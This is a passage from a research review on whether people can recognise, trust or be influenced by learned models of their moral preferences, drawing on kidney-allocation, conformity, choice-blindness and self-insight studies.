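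The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and the AI that gave answers without reasons influenced them less. Average scores on the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity, were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. With about 41 people in each group, the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The index also can't be converted into a number of changed answers, so it is hard to say how large the effect was in practice.

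After answering aloud, participants entered their answer on a private form. The spoken and private answers differed 56% of the time in the group with human actors, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the AI that did not. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people who followed the AI's reasoning had really updated their judgement, whereas many of those who followed the human majority were avoiding disapproval. Mere politeness towards the AI is unlikely, because participants rarely gave a different answer in private. However, they filled in the form during the same session, so their answers do not show whether the new judgements lasted.

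A learned weight comes without an argument, so it resembles the bare answer more than the reasoned one, which suggests it would influence the shift workers fairly weakly. But the supposed AI in Russia gave its own opinion about trolleys, while the scheduling tool described the worker based on the worker's own answers. People have more reason to believe such a description and may find it harder to dispute. Neither the conformity experiment nor the false-feedback studies measured how persuasive a genuine description of this kind is.

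The interviews after the conformity experiment suggest that people are poor judges of whether they have deferred. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons said the AI had given something of a hint, but felt that the decision was entirely their own. Venerina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people followed moral advice from ChatGPT and underestimated its influence. W19's feeling that she had learned something about herself therefore fits all three readings.

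### When the weights describe someone else's decisions

People can also dispute the weights a model has learned. Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberating with AI*, gave nine students and seven faculty members at a US university a linear model of past admissions to a master's programme, fitted to data on 2,207 applicants. The participants treated its weights as evidence of how the admissions committees had behaved. Students were surprised that research awards counted slightly against an applicant and that work experience counted strongly in favour. One faculty member, F4, took the weights on the GRE, a standardised test, as a sign of how much past committees had relied on it. Another, F2, looked through individual applicants and suspected that "we" had overvalued the test's quantitative part.

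All participants still opposed fully automated admissions, though some wanted help from a model. One student suggested using it to check reviewers for bias.

People can criticise a committee's weights more easily than they can reject their own, and faculty members, most of whom had served on a committee, were less surprised by the model than students were. The sessions also show how readily people can explain a weight. P7, a student, wondered whether test scores had so much weight to balance out the prestige of an applicant's earlier college. This may be right, but nothing in the model supports it. Test scores and college prestige are probably correlated, so the split between their weights may be partly arbitrary, as with income and poverty in the food-donation study. A worker who sees an unexpected weight in her own model could just as easily invent an explanation for it and believe it.

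Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much anyone's views changed, so their study shows the kinds of reactions people have but not how often seeing a model changes their minds.

### How much people change without any feedback

Researchers can't tell whether a model changed someone's view unless they know how much that view would have changed without it. Two studies of kidney allocation provide this baseline by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly, without giving them feedback on their answers.

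The studies use two measures. The first, *response stability*, is the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated question. If Ruth, from the first section, chooses between patients A and B ten times and picks A eight times, her response stability is 80% and her instability is 20%. The lowest possible stability is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin each time would average about 62% over ten showings, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

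Given her weights from the first section, we would expect Ruth to pick B three or four times in ten, so an unstable answer does not mean that her priorities have changed.

*Model stability* is how often two models of the same person, fitted to answers from different sessions, pick the same patient. Suppose Ruth's weight per dependent falls from 0.8 in the first session to 0.4 in the second, while her weight per life year stays at 0.1. One dependent then counts as much as eight life years in the first model and four in the second. Now suppose one patient has one more dependent than the other but would gain fewer life years. Both models choose that patient if the difference is three years, and both choose the other patient if it is ten. They disagree only if the difference is between four and eight years.

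Keswani and colleagues make each pair of models predict 10,000 random comparisons and then correct for agreement that would arise by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Ruth's two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Identical models score 1, and models that agree only as often as chance score 0.

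#### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, all of whom had answered at least 300 questions. Every session included the same six comparisons. Response stability was about 99% where nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and between 86% and 88% on the three divisive comparisons in the second study. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to a repeated question.

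Carelessness does not seem to explain much of this. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and on the repeated questions they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. Answers were least stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, so people mostly wavered on close calls. This is a problem for anyone fitting a model, because close calls provide the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

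Boerstler and colleagues then compared models fitted to separate sessions. As a benchmark, they also fitted models to the answers of a hypothetical person who always applied one fixed rule. The table shows how often two models chose the same patient, with no correction for agreement by chance. The models are random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
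|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Invented person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Even the invented person's models differed on more than a tenth of the pairs, because 60 answers are not enough to determine a model precisely. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore arise even if that person answered consistently.

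Boerstler and colleagues concluded from the rest of it that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The benchmark does not quite support this, because a person whose weights never change still gives some erratic answers, and these would also make the session models differ. The small gap between the first and third rows also does not show that people agree with themselves barely more than with strangers. The models of different people used the answers from all of each person's sessions, so the shortage of data affected them less.

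#### Is it drift or noise?

Keswani and colleagues' larger study has better evidence that some views do change. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Noise alone could explain all of the changed answers described in the first section (6% to 20%), but not this decline, because noise is as likely to change an answer after two days as after eight. The correlation between time and agreement was weak (−0.12), so any drift over these few days was probably small for most people.

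They also found that people with stable answers increasingly relied on whichever feature they already considered most important. Nobody had shown these people a model or suggested that they simplify. In other studies, some of what looks like a response to feedback could therefore be an effect of practice.

To see how instability affects prediction, Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median on both measures. This put 147 people in the more stable half on both and 153 in the less stable half on both. For neural networks trained on each person's own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the less stable group. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points. Part of the difference is unavoidable because erratic answers are harder to predict. But models of the less stable group also went out of date within days.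 Their error rose as more questions passed after fitting, for three of the four sessions that the researchers used to fit them.

The shift workers answered about half as many questions per model as people did in one of these kidney sessions. A second round of comparisons, with no feedback in between, would probably have given many of them noticeably different weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. People differed from one another in stable ways, but estimates of a person's weights reproduced poorly when that person had given only a few answers. People's stated priorities were still informative, but how informative depended on whether the researchers wanted to explain what people noticed, estimate their weights, or predict their next choice.

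### Which version of a person's model should count

An employer scheduling W19 next week could use either the ratings she gave at the start or the learned weights she preferred at the end. Her agreement with the learned weights is some evidence for them, because she had just worked through the comparisons and could explain what had changed. It would be much better evidence if she still agreed a week later. The employer could show her two schedules that the models rank differently, such as 38 hours including a Saturday and 30 hours with weekends free, and ask which she would rather work. This would also protect her from a badly fitted model, since she would be judging actual schedules rather than weights.

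A simple alternative is to use the latest version. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise so that workers can update their models, and a person who has thought harder about a question usually has a better answer. But Keswani and colleagues point out that people who came to rely on a single feature may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later model better, or may have tired of reading eight facts about every patient, in which case the earlier model reflects more careful thought. A record of choices looks the same in both cases, so they argue for also asking people for their reasons. The latest version is also the most likely to be influenced by what the tool has just displayed.

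If a person's answers change only in close calls, their views may not have changed. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time while following the same strategy. Combining all of that person's answers gives a better estimate of their weights than any single session does. But the result still matters to the patients, so a model used for real decisions should be able to report a tie instead of always choosing one patient.

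Combining answers is a mistake if the person has changed their mind. In Ruth's first model, a dependent was worth eight life years, and in her second, four. If the difference is noise, an average of about six is the best available estimate of her view. If she decided between the sessions that she had been favoring parents too much, then four is her view, and the average describes a position she never held. Whoever is building the model cannot tell from her answers alone which of these happened, and would need to ask her.

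## Can people tell their own model from another?

If a person looks at a learned model and says "yes, that is my view", that is some evidence that the model is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people would say yes to a wrong model. Suppose 90% of people would accept an accurate model of themselves and 30% would accept an inaccurate one. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 75% after hearing a yes. If 80% would accept an inaccurate model, a yes should raise it only to 53%.

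The food-donation and shift-worker studies can't show how often people accept a wrong model, because each person saw only two descriptions of themselves. People may do so often, since most of the shift workers preferred schedule models that did little better than guessing on average.

### A line-up of models

One way to test this is to hide a person's model among decoys, such as models fitted to other people, and ask the person to pick their own. With k models in the line-up, a random guess is right one time in k. One correct pick from five models proves little, because a guesser would be right 20% of the time. Results from a group can be more convincing. If the 15 people who finished the food-donation study had each faced a line-up of five, guessing would have produced about three correct picks on average, and seven or more only about one time in 55.

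The choice of decoys determines what the test measures. If the decoys are other participants' models, a correct pick shows that a person can tell themselves from their peers, which is harder if the peers think alike. The group's average model is a tougher decoy because it will look sensible to nearly everyone. All the models must also have the same form. Otherwise, people could recognize their own by the shape of its graph, as some volunteers in the food-donation study may have done with their stepped rules.

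Researchers should also include some line-ups that contain only decoys and let people answer "none of these", because a forced choice can't show whether someone would have accepted whichever model they were shown. Before running the line-ups, they should check that each person's model predicts that person's held-out answers better than the decoys do. If it doesn't, a wrong pick may not be the person's mistake. Many of the shift workers' schedule models would probably have failed this check.

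### Different weights, similar choices

Decoys can be hard to reject because models with quite different weights often choose the same option. Take a version of Ruth's kidney model with four features, rescaled to a common range so that the weights are comparable. If the differences between patients on the four features are independent and follow the same bell curve, two linear models with weights w and v disagree on a share of pairs equal to

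θ / 180°, where cos θ = (w·v) / (|w| |v|).

Here θ is the angle between the two lists of weights when each is drawn as an arrow. The table compares Ruth's model with four decoys.

| Model | Dependents | Life years | Waiting time | Working hours | Same choice as Ruth's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Top two and bottom two swapped | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| All features equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 87% |
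| Dependents only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| Ruth's order reversed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 73% |

A model that reverses the order of Ruth's priorities still picks the same patient as her own model nearly three times in four, because all these models count every feature in a patient's favour. Models of different real people overlapped about as much in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, agreeing on about 74% of pairs.

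Reviewing decisions one by one is therefore a slow way to identify a decoy. Over 50 random questions, the first decoy in the table would differ from Ruth's model on about six. Most of the six would be close calls, where her answers are least reliable. If she sided with her own model two times out of three on those questions, the decoy would match her answers at least as often as her model did about one time in three. Researchers can learn more from the same number of questions by selecting pairs on which the models disagree, as the experiment in *From Weights to Words* does.

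A graph of the weights shows the difference at once, because the first decoy gives more weight to life years than to dependents. But this helps Ruth only if she knows which of the two matters more to her.

### Doctors and their prescribing policies

Psychologists tested this kind of self-knowledge long before anyone fitted models to kidney choices. They asked people to judge many cases, fitted a linear model to each person's judgements, and called the model's weights that person's "policy". People often described their own policies inaccurately. In 1989, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty began testing whether people could still recognise a policy they could not put into words, by asking participants to pick out their own from a set.

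In experiments by Reilly and Doherty, participants judged how attractive they found job offers or potential room-mates. They picked out the policies learned from their own judgments far more often than expected by chance. Harries recounts these results in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), a doctoral thesis that repeated the test with doctors. In the second experiment, reported in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty varied the number of features and whether they were correlated, as features usually are in life.

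Participants recognised their own policies best with 12 uncorrelated features, the condition in which their judgements agreed least with one another. With 12 correlated features, they described their weights more accurately, with an average correlation between stated and learned weights of 0.92, compared with 0.69 in the uncorrelated condition. But they recognised their policies less often, presumably because participants agreed more, which made their policies harder to tell apart.

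Harries tested 32 British general practitioners who had earlier judged how likely they were to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. An average of ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of weights: their own and 11 drawn at random from the other doctors' policies. The doctor picked three charts that might be theirs and ranked them. Harries ran the test once with weights learned from the doctors' judgments and once with the importance ratings the doctors had given after the original task. The table leaves out hormone replacement therapy, for which no more than nine doctors took the test.

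| Decision | Weights shown | Own chart among the three picked | Own chart ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipid-lowering drugs | Learned | 17 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Lipid-lowering drugs | Stated | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Migraine prevention | Learned | 12 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Migraine prevention | Stated | 12 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Expected from guessing | | 7.5 of 30 | 2.5 of 30 |

The lipid results are clearly better than guessing, which would produce 17 or more hits less than once in 4,000 tries. The migraine results are weaker than they appear in the thesis. Harries gives a probability of 0.029 for 12 hits, but that is the chance of guessing exactly 12, and guessing would produce 12 or more about 5% of the time. Again, the policies were more alike in the task where recognition was poorer.

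The last column matters most for anyone who plans to show people a single model. Even for lipid-lowering drugs, 23 of the 30 doctors ranked a colleague's learned policy as more likely to be theirs than their own. Many of them might well have accepted that colleague's chart as their own if Harries had shown them only that one. After ten months, the doctors may have forgotten how they weighed 13 facts about imaginary patients, and some may have changed their practice. A person who sees a model minutes after answering the questions should do better.

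The doctors were not reliably better at finding their stated ratings than their learned weights. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, a journal article on the experiment, also reports this result. In three of Reilly and Doherty's four conditions, by contrast, people recognised their stated weights more easily. They may have remembered an unusual number they had given, which would be much harder after ten months.

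Harries also found little sign that the doctors who recognised their learned policies described those policies more accurately. For lipid-lowering drugs, the average correlation between stated and learned weights was 0.68 among those who found their own chart and 0.63 among those who did not. For migraine, the averages were 0.72 and 0.69. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Harries suggests that doctors may have picked the right chart without much self-knowledge, by looking for the one closest to accepted good practice. Doctors whose own ratings had followed accepted practice would then find them, and those with unusual ratings would not. In support of this, the doctors who found their own stated ratings had ratings more similar to the others on display than did the doctors who failed. If they had relied on what made their ratings distinctive, one would expect the reverse.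 Harries also considers an explanation more favorable to the doctors, that those who had thought hard about a treatment both converged on similar policies and remembered them.

The same problem could easily arise with moral models. Someone who sees several charts of who should get a kidney may choose the one they would be proudest of. A line-up could test for this by including a decoy that other people had rated as especially admirable.

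### How well people can report their weights

In more recent research, people appear better informed about their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features. Participants then reported how much weight they thought they had given each feature. Each of three studies included about 240 people after exclusions.

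The correlation between a person's reported and learned weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists who predicted the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average, and only 3 of them guessed as high as 0.80.

Part of this accuracy came from people with very simple policies. About half the participants in the home studies used a single feature, so they only had to name it. Without such participants, the averages fell slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82, and the average for films fell to 0.52.

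Morris and colleagues also tested whether people were just inferring their weights from their choices, as an outsider could. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own weights that others do not infer from their choices. This is some reason to value a person's opinion of a model as well as its predictive accuracy.

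These results do not show how well people would pick their own model out of a line-up. The doctors' correlations of 0.63 to 0.72 lie inside the range that Morris and colleagues found, yet most of those doctors ranked somebody else's policy first. Morris and colleagues' participants also had the advantages of knowing from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing and of reporting their weights immediately afterwards. And choosing a holiday home is not a moral decision, so they were under little pressure to claim that they cared about particular features.

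Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers found no reliable predictor of accuracy among people's reasoning ability, attention, experience with such choices, and ratings of their own introspectiveness. An interviewer who shows people their models therefore can't assume that those who seem self-aware are better at recognizing their own.

Keswani and colleagues compared how important each feature was in models learned from people's moral choices with how important those people said it was, in an appendix to their study of repeated kidney decisions. At the end of the fifth session, the remaining participants scored how strongly each of the eight features had influenced them, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in words.

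The gaps between the features people used and those they reported as important were largest among people whose answers were the most stable. The researchers had expected the largest gaps among people who kept changing their answers. People with stable answers relied on very few features but reported several as important, while people with less stable answers used many features and reported using many. The difference between the groups was only just significant for the scores (p = 0.05) and was not significant for the rankings or the written strategies.

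The scoring scale may explain much of this. People could give a feature at most three points for or against a patient. Someone who decided almost entirely by life years might give that feature 3 points and each of the other seven 1 point, just to show they had read them. Life years would then account for 30% of the points, while its weight in the learned model might be 80%. This person would look accurate if the features were compared by rank, but not if they were compared by score. Keswani and colleagues compared groups with one another and give no benchmark for guessing, so their appendix does not show how accurate people were overall.

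Harries also found that doctors overstate how many features they use. On average, only about four of the 12 or 13 facts about a patient detectably influenced a doctor's judgements, but doctors rated others as important too. In another experiment, the facts were hidden and 30 doctors chose which ones to reveal. Their importance ratings matched how often they had looked at each fact more closely than how much it had affected their decisions. People may remember considering a patient's weight and report that it mattered, even if it never changed their choice.

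An accurate model could therefore look too simple to the person it describes. Someone who always favours the patient with more life years to gain might see one tall bar and seven flat ones and feel that the model left out most of what they considered. A decoy with more even weights might seem to describe them better.

### Defending an opinion one did not give

People can also accept a plainly wrong account of their moral views. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues such as government surveillance of e-mail. The researchers then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

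When the person turned the page, a slip of paper with two of the three original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering versions with the opposite meaning. A person who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

People missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Hall and colleagues call this choice blindness. The unnoticed reversals moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on average, and people missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen the very end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing, but politically active people noticed more often when the statements concerned current issues.

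Three raters who did not know the participants' original answers read transcripts of their explanations and unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once. The explanations also matched the reversed ratings in strength. A fluent explanation of why a model fits is therefore poor evidence that it fits.

The people who did notice a problem almost never suspected the survey. They thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Someone who disagrees with a learned weight might likewise blame their own answers instead of the model.

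The experiment probably overstates how readily people would accept a wrong model. Participants had good reason to trust what seemed to be their own handwritten answers, whereas people know that an algorithm's estimate can be mistaken. The reversal also changed only a word or two in a statement they had already read, while a graph of weights would be new to them and they would be likely to inspect it more closely. On the other hand, a wrong weight may be harder to notice, because most people have a better idea of whether they support surveillance than of whether a dependent should count for eight life years or four.

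### Descriptions that fit everyone

People can also accept a description of themselves because it is true of almost anybody, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch. Each student believed it was an individual sketch based on a test they had taken. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

Unlike the false descriptions involved in choice blindness, a Barnum description may be true, but it contains no information about the individual. A list of numerical weights is less open to this problem than a verbal description because it specifies particular trade-offs. But researchers often explain a model in words or as a simple graph. For example, the statement "you put need first, but you also consider what is practical" would have suited most participants in the food-donation study.

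Researchers could measure the effect by presenting the group's average model to everyone as their own. If 70% accepted it, and 75% accepted the model actually fitted to them, most of the acceptances would reflect what the group had in common. This might not matter to an organisation that only wants a combined ranking, but it would matter a great deal to a person whose model is supposed to vote for them when they disagree with the majority.

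### Feeling too unusual for a machine

People also show a bias in the opposite direction. Purcell and Bonnefon (2023), in *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, studied attitudes to AI systems that would rate a person's moral character or values from their behaviour. In a representative sample of 446 people in the UK, 40% found it unacceptable for AI to score moral traits and 26% found it acceptable. People who expected the scores to be accurate were more likely to accept them.

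Purcell and Bonnefon then tested how unusual people believe they are. About 500 people answered 30 questions about their moral preferences and saw a summary of their own profile, which was high or low on each of care, fairness, loyalty and authority, making 16 possible profiles. The researchers then showed them a bar chart, without labels, of how common each profile was among 131,015 people who had answered the same questions for an earlier project, and asked which bar was theirs.

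Of these participants, 88% chose a bar that was too short, so they thought their profile was rarer than it was. A second group of about 500 could earn money for a correct guess and still underestimated how common their profile was. Some of this underestimation would happen even if people guessed at random, because most people have common profiles and most of the other bars are shorter than theirs. But people guessing at random would choose the tallest bars as often as any others, and very few participants chose those.

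In a final study, 506 participants tended to expect AI to make more mistakes with unusual moral profiles than with typical ones. The more strongly they expected this, the worse they thought AI would do at scoring them personally. An unplanned follow-up analysis suggests that this link held only for people who thought AI had trouble with unusual profiles.

Someone with these beliefs might reject an accurate model because it looks ordinary. However, Purcell and Bonnefon asked people what they expected from a hypothetical system that would judge their character for others to see. They did not show anyone a model and ask whether it was right. People may be more open to a model they have built from their own answers to represent them. Opinions of AI may also have shifted since 2023.

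### Which mistake is more likely?

The two biases do not cancel out, even if they are equally strong, because they change the meaning of a yes and a no in different ways. The rates in this table are invented, and the last two columns assume that half of the models shown are right.

| | Accept a right model | Accept a wrong model | Chance the model is right after a yes | Chance the model is right after a no |
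|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little bias | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Too ready to accept | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Too ready to reject | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |

When someone who distrusts machines accepts a model as accurate, that is stronger evidence for the model than acceptance by someone who goes along with whatever they are shown. But a sceptic's rejection is weaker evidence against a model, because sceptics reject many accurate ones.

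People shown a model labelled as theirs seem more likely to wrongly accept it than to wrongly reject it. Hall and colleagues observed people accepting and defending false accounts of their views, whereas Purcell and Bonnefon's evidence is about what people expect. Scepticism probably matters more earlier, when people decide whether to take part. Those who feel too unusual for a machine to model may decline, and studies of volunteers would then underestimate how common this attitude is.

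Chan and colleagues' false-feedback experiment is somewhat reassuring because some participants rejected the verdict they were given and then chose accordingly. This shows that people can reject a wrong verdict when it concerns only two features and they clearly prefer one. A model with eight weights is harder to check, and a person may accept the whole model because its largest weight looks right.

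A line-up avoids much of the trouble that both biases cause. All the models come from the same algorithm, so trusting or distrusting machines gives people no reason to prefer one over another. Vanity could still affect the choice, since people may pick the most admirable or most unusual model, but researchers can detect this by checking whether people who choose wrongly tend to pick the same decoys.

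None of the studies of moral models described so far used decoys, and Keswani and colleagues collected self-reports without showing people a model. Decoys would have been easy to add to the food-donation study, because by the third session the researchers had fitted a model to every participant, using the same features for each.

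## When the model predicts the choice but not the reasoning

A line-up can show whether people recognise their own weights, but every chart in it represents their decisions as a weighing of features. Someone who decides in another way may agree that a model correctly predicts nearly all of their answers and still object that it doesn't describe how they think.

The most detailed accounts of how people reason about such choices come from the interviews about kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues held between January and July 2024.

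### Twenty interviews about kidneys

The researchers recruited 20 US adults through Prolific, an online service that finds research participants, and paid each at least $20. Thirteen were women, nobody who gave an age was over 53, and the group leaned liberal on average. Participants did not need experience with kidney disease.

The interviewer explained what dialysis involves, then asked each person to imagine joining a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They first discussed which facts about a patient should count. Almost everyone brought up age without prompting, and almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. Participants disagreed about whether dependents, past drinking and criminal records should count.

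Each person then thought aloud through three pairwise comparisons. The first set two features the person had just called relevant against each other, with everything else equal. The other two were the same for everyone and described patients by life years gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes. The researchers took these two from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where people had often changed their answers to them. This group was also divided, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in the second comparison and 12 in the third.

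Next, the interviewer showed five strategies and asked how well each described what the person had been doing, from "not at all" to "perfectly":

- going with your gut
- choosing the option you would regret least
- choosing the option that gives you the most satisfaction or pride
- stringing together if-then statements with cut-offs
- giving each feature a priority weight, then adding or comparing the weights

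Most people rated the last two highest, and weights ranked first. These ratings seem to support linear models, but the reasons people had given a few minutes earlier fit such models less well.

### Where a linear formula and a person part ways

Ten of the 20 people used a threshold or some other non-linear rule, rather than counting every extra dependent or year the same as a linear model does. P18 saw dependents as "more binary", because losing a parent is an enormous harm whether it happens to one child or two. P3 and P9 also cared only whether a patient had any dependents, a rule that can't be represented by a single weight on the number of dependents.

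Some of the thresholds may have come from the interview itself. The interviewer had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and four people treated waiting time as important only once it reached about five years. That is a sensible use of the information, but the same people might have set a different threshold after a different briefing.

Seven people ignored differences they thought too small to matter. In the second comparison, P18 noticed that the patients were two years apart on the waiting list, called this small, and decided by life years. A linear model would have added the two years to the total, which could have changed the result in a close case.

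Other people let one feature change the importance of another. P2 and P11 said that child dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough that they are likely to be. P14 chose a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years, since 10 years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child. The dependent made those years worth more to P14, and a model that gives years gained a fixed weight cannot reflect this.

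P17's case is less clear. P17 reported putting more weight on waiting time in the third comparison than in the second, because the patients were closer on everything else. The weight may have changed, but it may also have stayed fixed, since the same weight on waiting time accounts for more of the gap between the two scores when other differences are smaller. People who say that a feature "mattered more this time" may mean that its weight changed, which is a problem for a linear model, or that it accounted for more of the gap, which is not.

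Finally, eight people settled at least one hard choice by a single feature. P5 found the third comparison really difficult and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", went with the patient who would gain 20 years instead of 10. P13 thought the pros and cons in the same comparison cancelled out, and picked whoever had waited longest. Of the four mismatches, this is the easiest for a linear model to imitate. The model can give one feature such a large weight that the others never outweigh it, and P13's reasoning is close to what the formula does when the other differences add up to nearly zero. But P5 turned to life years only after failing to decide in other ways, and a fixed weight cannot represent a feature that decides only hard choices.

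Four people used a method closer to the formula. P15 gave one patient three points for dependents, life years and normal weight, gave the other two points for working hours and waiting time, and added that dependents and life years counted for more. But a patient seems to have earned each point just by being ahead on that factor, regardless of how small the difference was.

### How a model can be accurate and still miss the rule

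Cousins and colleagues turned strategies from the interviews into simulated decision-makers. One gives a patient a point each for having any dependents, having waited more than six years, and gaining more life years than the other patient. Suppose Omar follows this rule, and a linear model fitted to his answers has weights of 0.5 per dependent, 0.2 per year of waiting and 0.1 per life year.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Omar's points, A to B | Model's scores, A to B |
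|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 dependents, 8 years waiting, 15 life years | 0 dependents, 3 years waiting, 10 life years | 3 to 0 | 4.1 to 1.6 |
| Easy | 1 dependent, 2 years waiting, 12 life years | 0 dependents, 4 years waiting, 8 life years | 2 to 0 | 2.1 to 1.6 |
| Hard | 3 dependents, 5 years waiting, 10 life years | 1 dependent, 7 years waiting, 12 life years | 1 to 3 | 3.5 to 3.1 |

In the last pair, the model favours A because of the two extra dependents, which Omar does not count. By his rule, the patients are tied on dependents and B is ahead on everything else. The case is hard only for someone who weighs the features, so Omar would find it easy and would see the model's choice as a blunder.

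In the simulation, Cousins and colleagues generated 1,000 choices from the rule, with random noise added. A logistic model predicted 74% of the held-out choices, and a model that recovered the thresholds predicted 76%. That two-point difference in test scores would not reveal that the logistic model had the wrong rule.

Better formulas can't remove every mismatch, because people can also agree on a weight but disagree about the reason for it. Some interviewees counted waiting time because long waits signal urgent need, others because of what the patient had already suffered on dialysis, and others because a queue should be fair. P7 thought past smoking and drinking mattered because they might predict how well a patient would look after the kidney, while P8 thought they should count against patients who had been warned. The two might give the same answers for years, then disagree about a patient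 who ignored every warning but later stopped drinking for good.

### Weights without numbers

People who favoured the weighting strategy could not say what their weights were. P7 ranked the chance of a successful transplant above time on the waiting list, and time on the waiting list above dependents, but like the others could not give numbers. This is a reason to learn weights from people's choices, but it also leaves people with little to check the learned weights against. P7 could object if a model put dependents first, but could hardly say whether dependents should count for half or a quarter as much as success.

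Keswani and colleagues found the strategy ratings less informative than the reasons people gave during the comparisons. In many cases, people confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. The first is the strategy they would recognise in a model, and the second is the one they would endorse.

Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed their opinion about whether a feature was relevant while explaining it. P13 had said that working hours should not matter, then used them in the second comparison as a sign of a patient's quality of life. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues found unstable answers without interviews, so interviews are not the only cause of such changes.

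### What people wanted from AI

P8 objected most clearly to a model that reasons differently, saying of AI systems, "They don't think like me." P8 worried that such a system might rank patients by priorities that P8 did not share. A model fitted to P8's own choices is meant to solve this problem, but it could have trouble following P8's thought process if that process was still taking shape. P8 changed position on dependents during the interview and was one of two people whose strategy did not seem clear or consistent to the researchers.

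Of the 13 people who thought AI could be useful, six suggested it could filter patients by preset criteria. P3 hoped that letting the computer do "the cold math" would spare them guilt. Of the 17 who wanted caution and human oversight, some feared errors or bias against marginalised groups, and P10 was most afraid of a system with no sense that a person's life has value. Six people said explicitly that a human should make the final decision.

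P12, P14 and P16 wanted nearly the opposite of what P8 wanted. They suspected they were biased, for example that they favoured patients with dependents because of their own experience as parents, and they hoped AI would be more objective. A model that faithfully reproduced their reasoning would disappoint them, because it would also reproduce their bias.

These attitudes may be somewhat too favourable. The interviewer said at the start that the research might help design an AI for such decisions. At the end, the interviewer asked whether such an AI would be helpful "in any way", a question that is easy to say yes to. People who sign up for online studies are probably also more comfortable with technology than most.

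Later work also shows a preference for AI that applies criteria people have already settled. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which half of 302 people considered AI that holds others to moral standards, and half considered AI that makes moral decisions itself. Average preference for AI was 46.9 in the first group and 34.5 in the second, though opinions within each group varied widely. In the second group, 52% mentioned that moral situations are unique, compared with 33% in the first. A learned model of someone's kidney choices falls between the two roles, because it applies a person's priorities but nobody wrote them down or approved them as rules.

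Nobody in the kidney interviews saw a model fitted to their own answers, and three comparisons would have been far too few to fit one. The interviews therefore show why people might reject an accurate model, but not whether they would. P18 might have objected to a model that was linear in the number of dependents, or might have decided that it was close enough. The interviews also record only what people said about their reasoning, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that unspoken considerations may have affected the choices.

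### Models that follow the steps people describe

Cousins and colleagues designed a model around the kinds of rules that the interviewees had described. It works in two stages. The first stage, which they call editing, converts each fact about a patient into a contribution to the patient's score, using a curve learned from the person's answers. The curve may be a straight line, a step or flat, as long as it never changes direction. The second stage adds up the contributions and compares the totals:

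P(A over B) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

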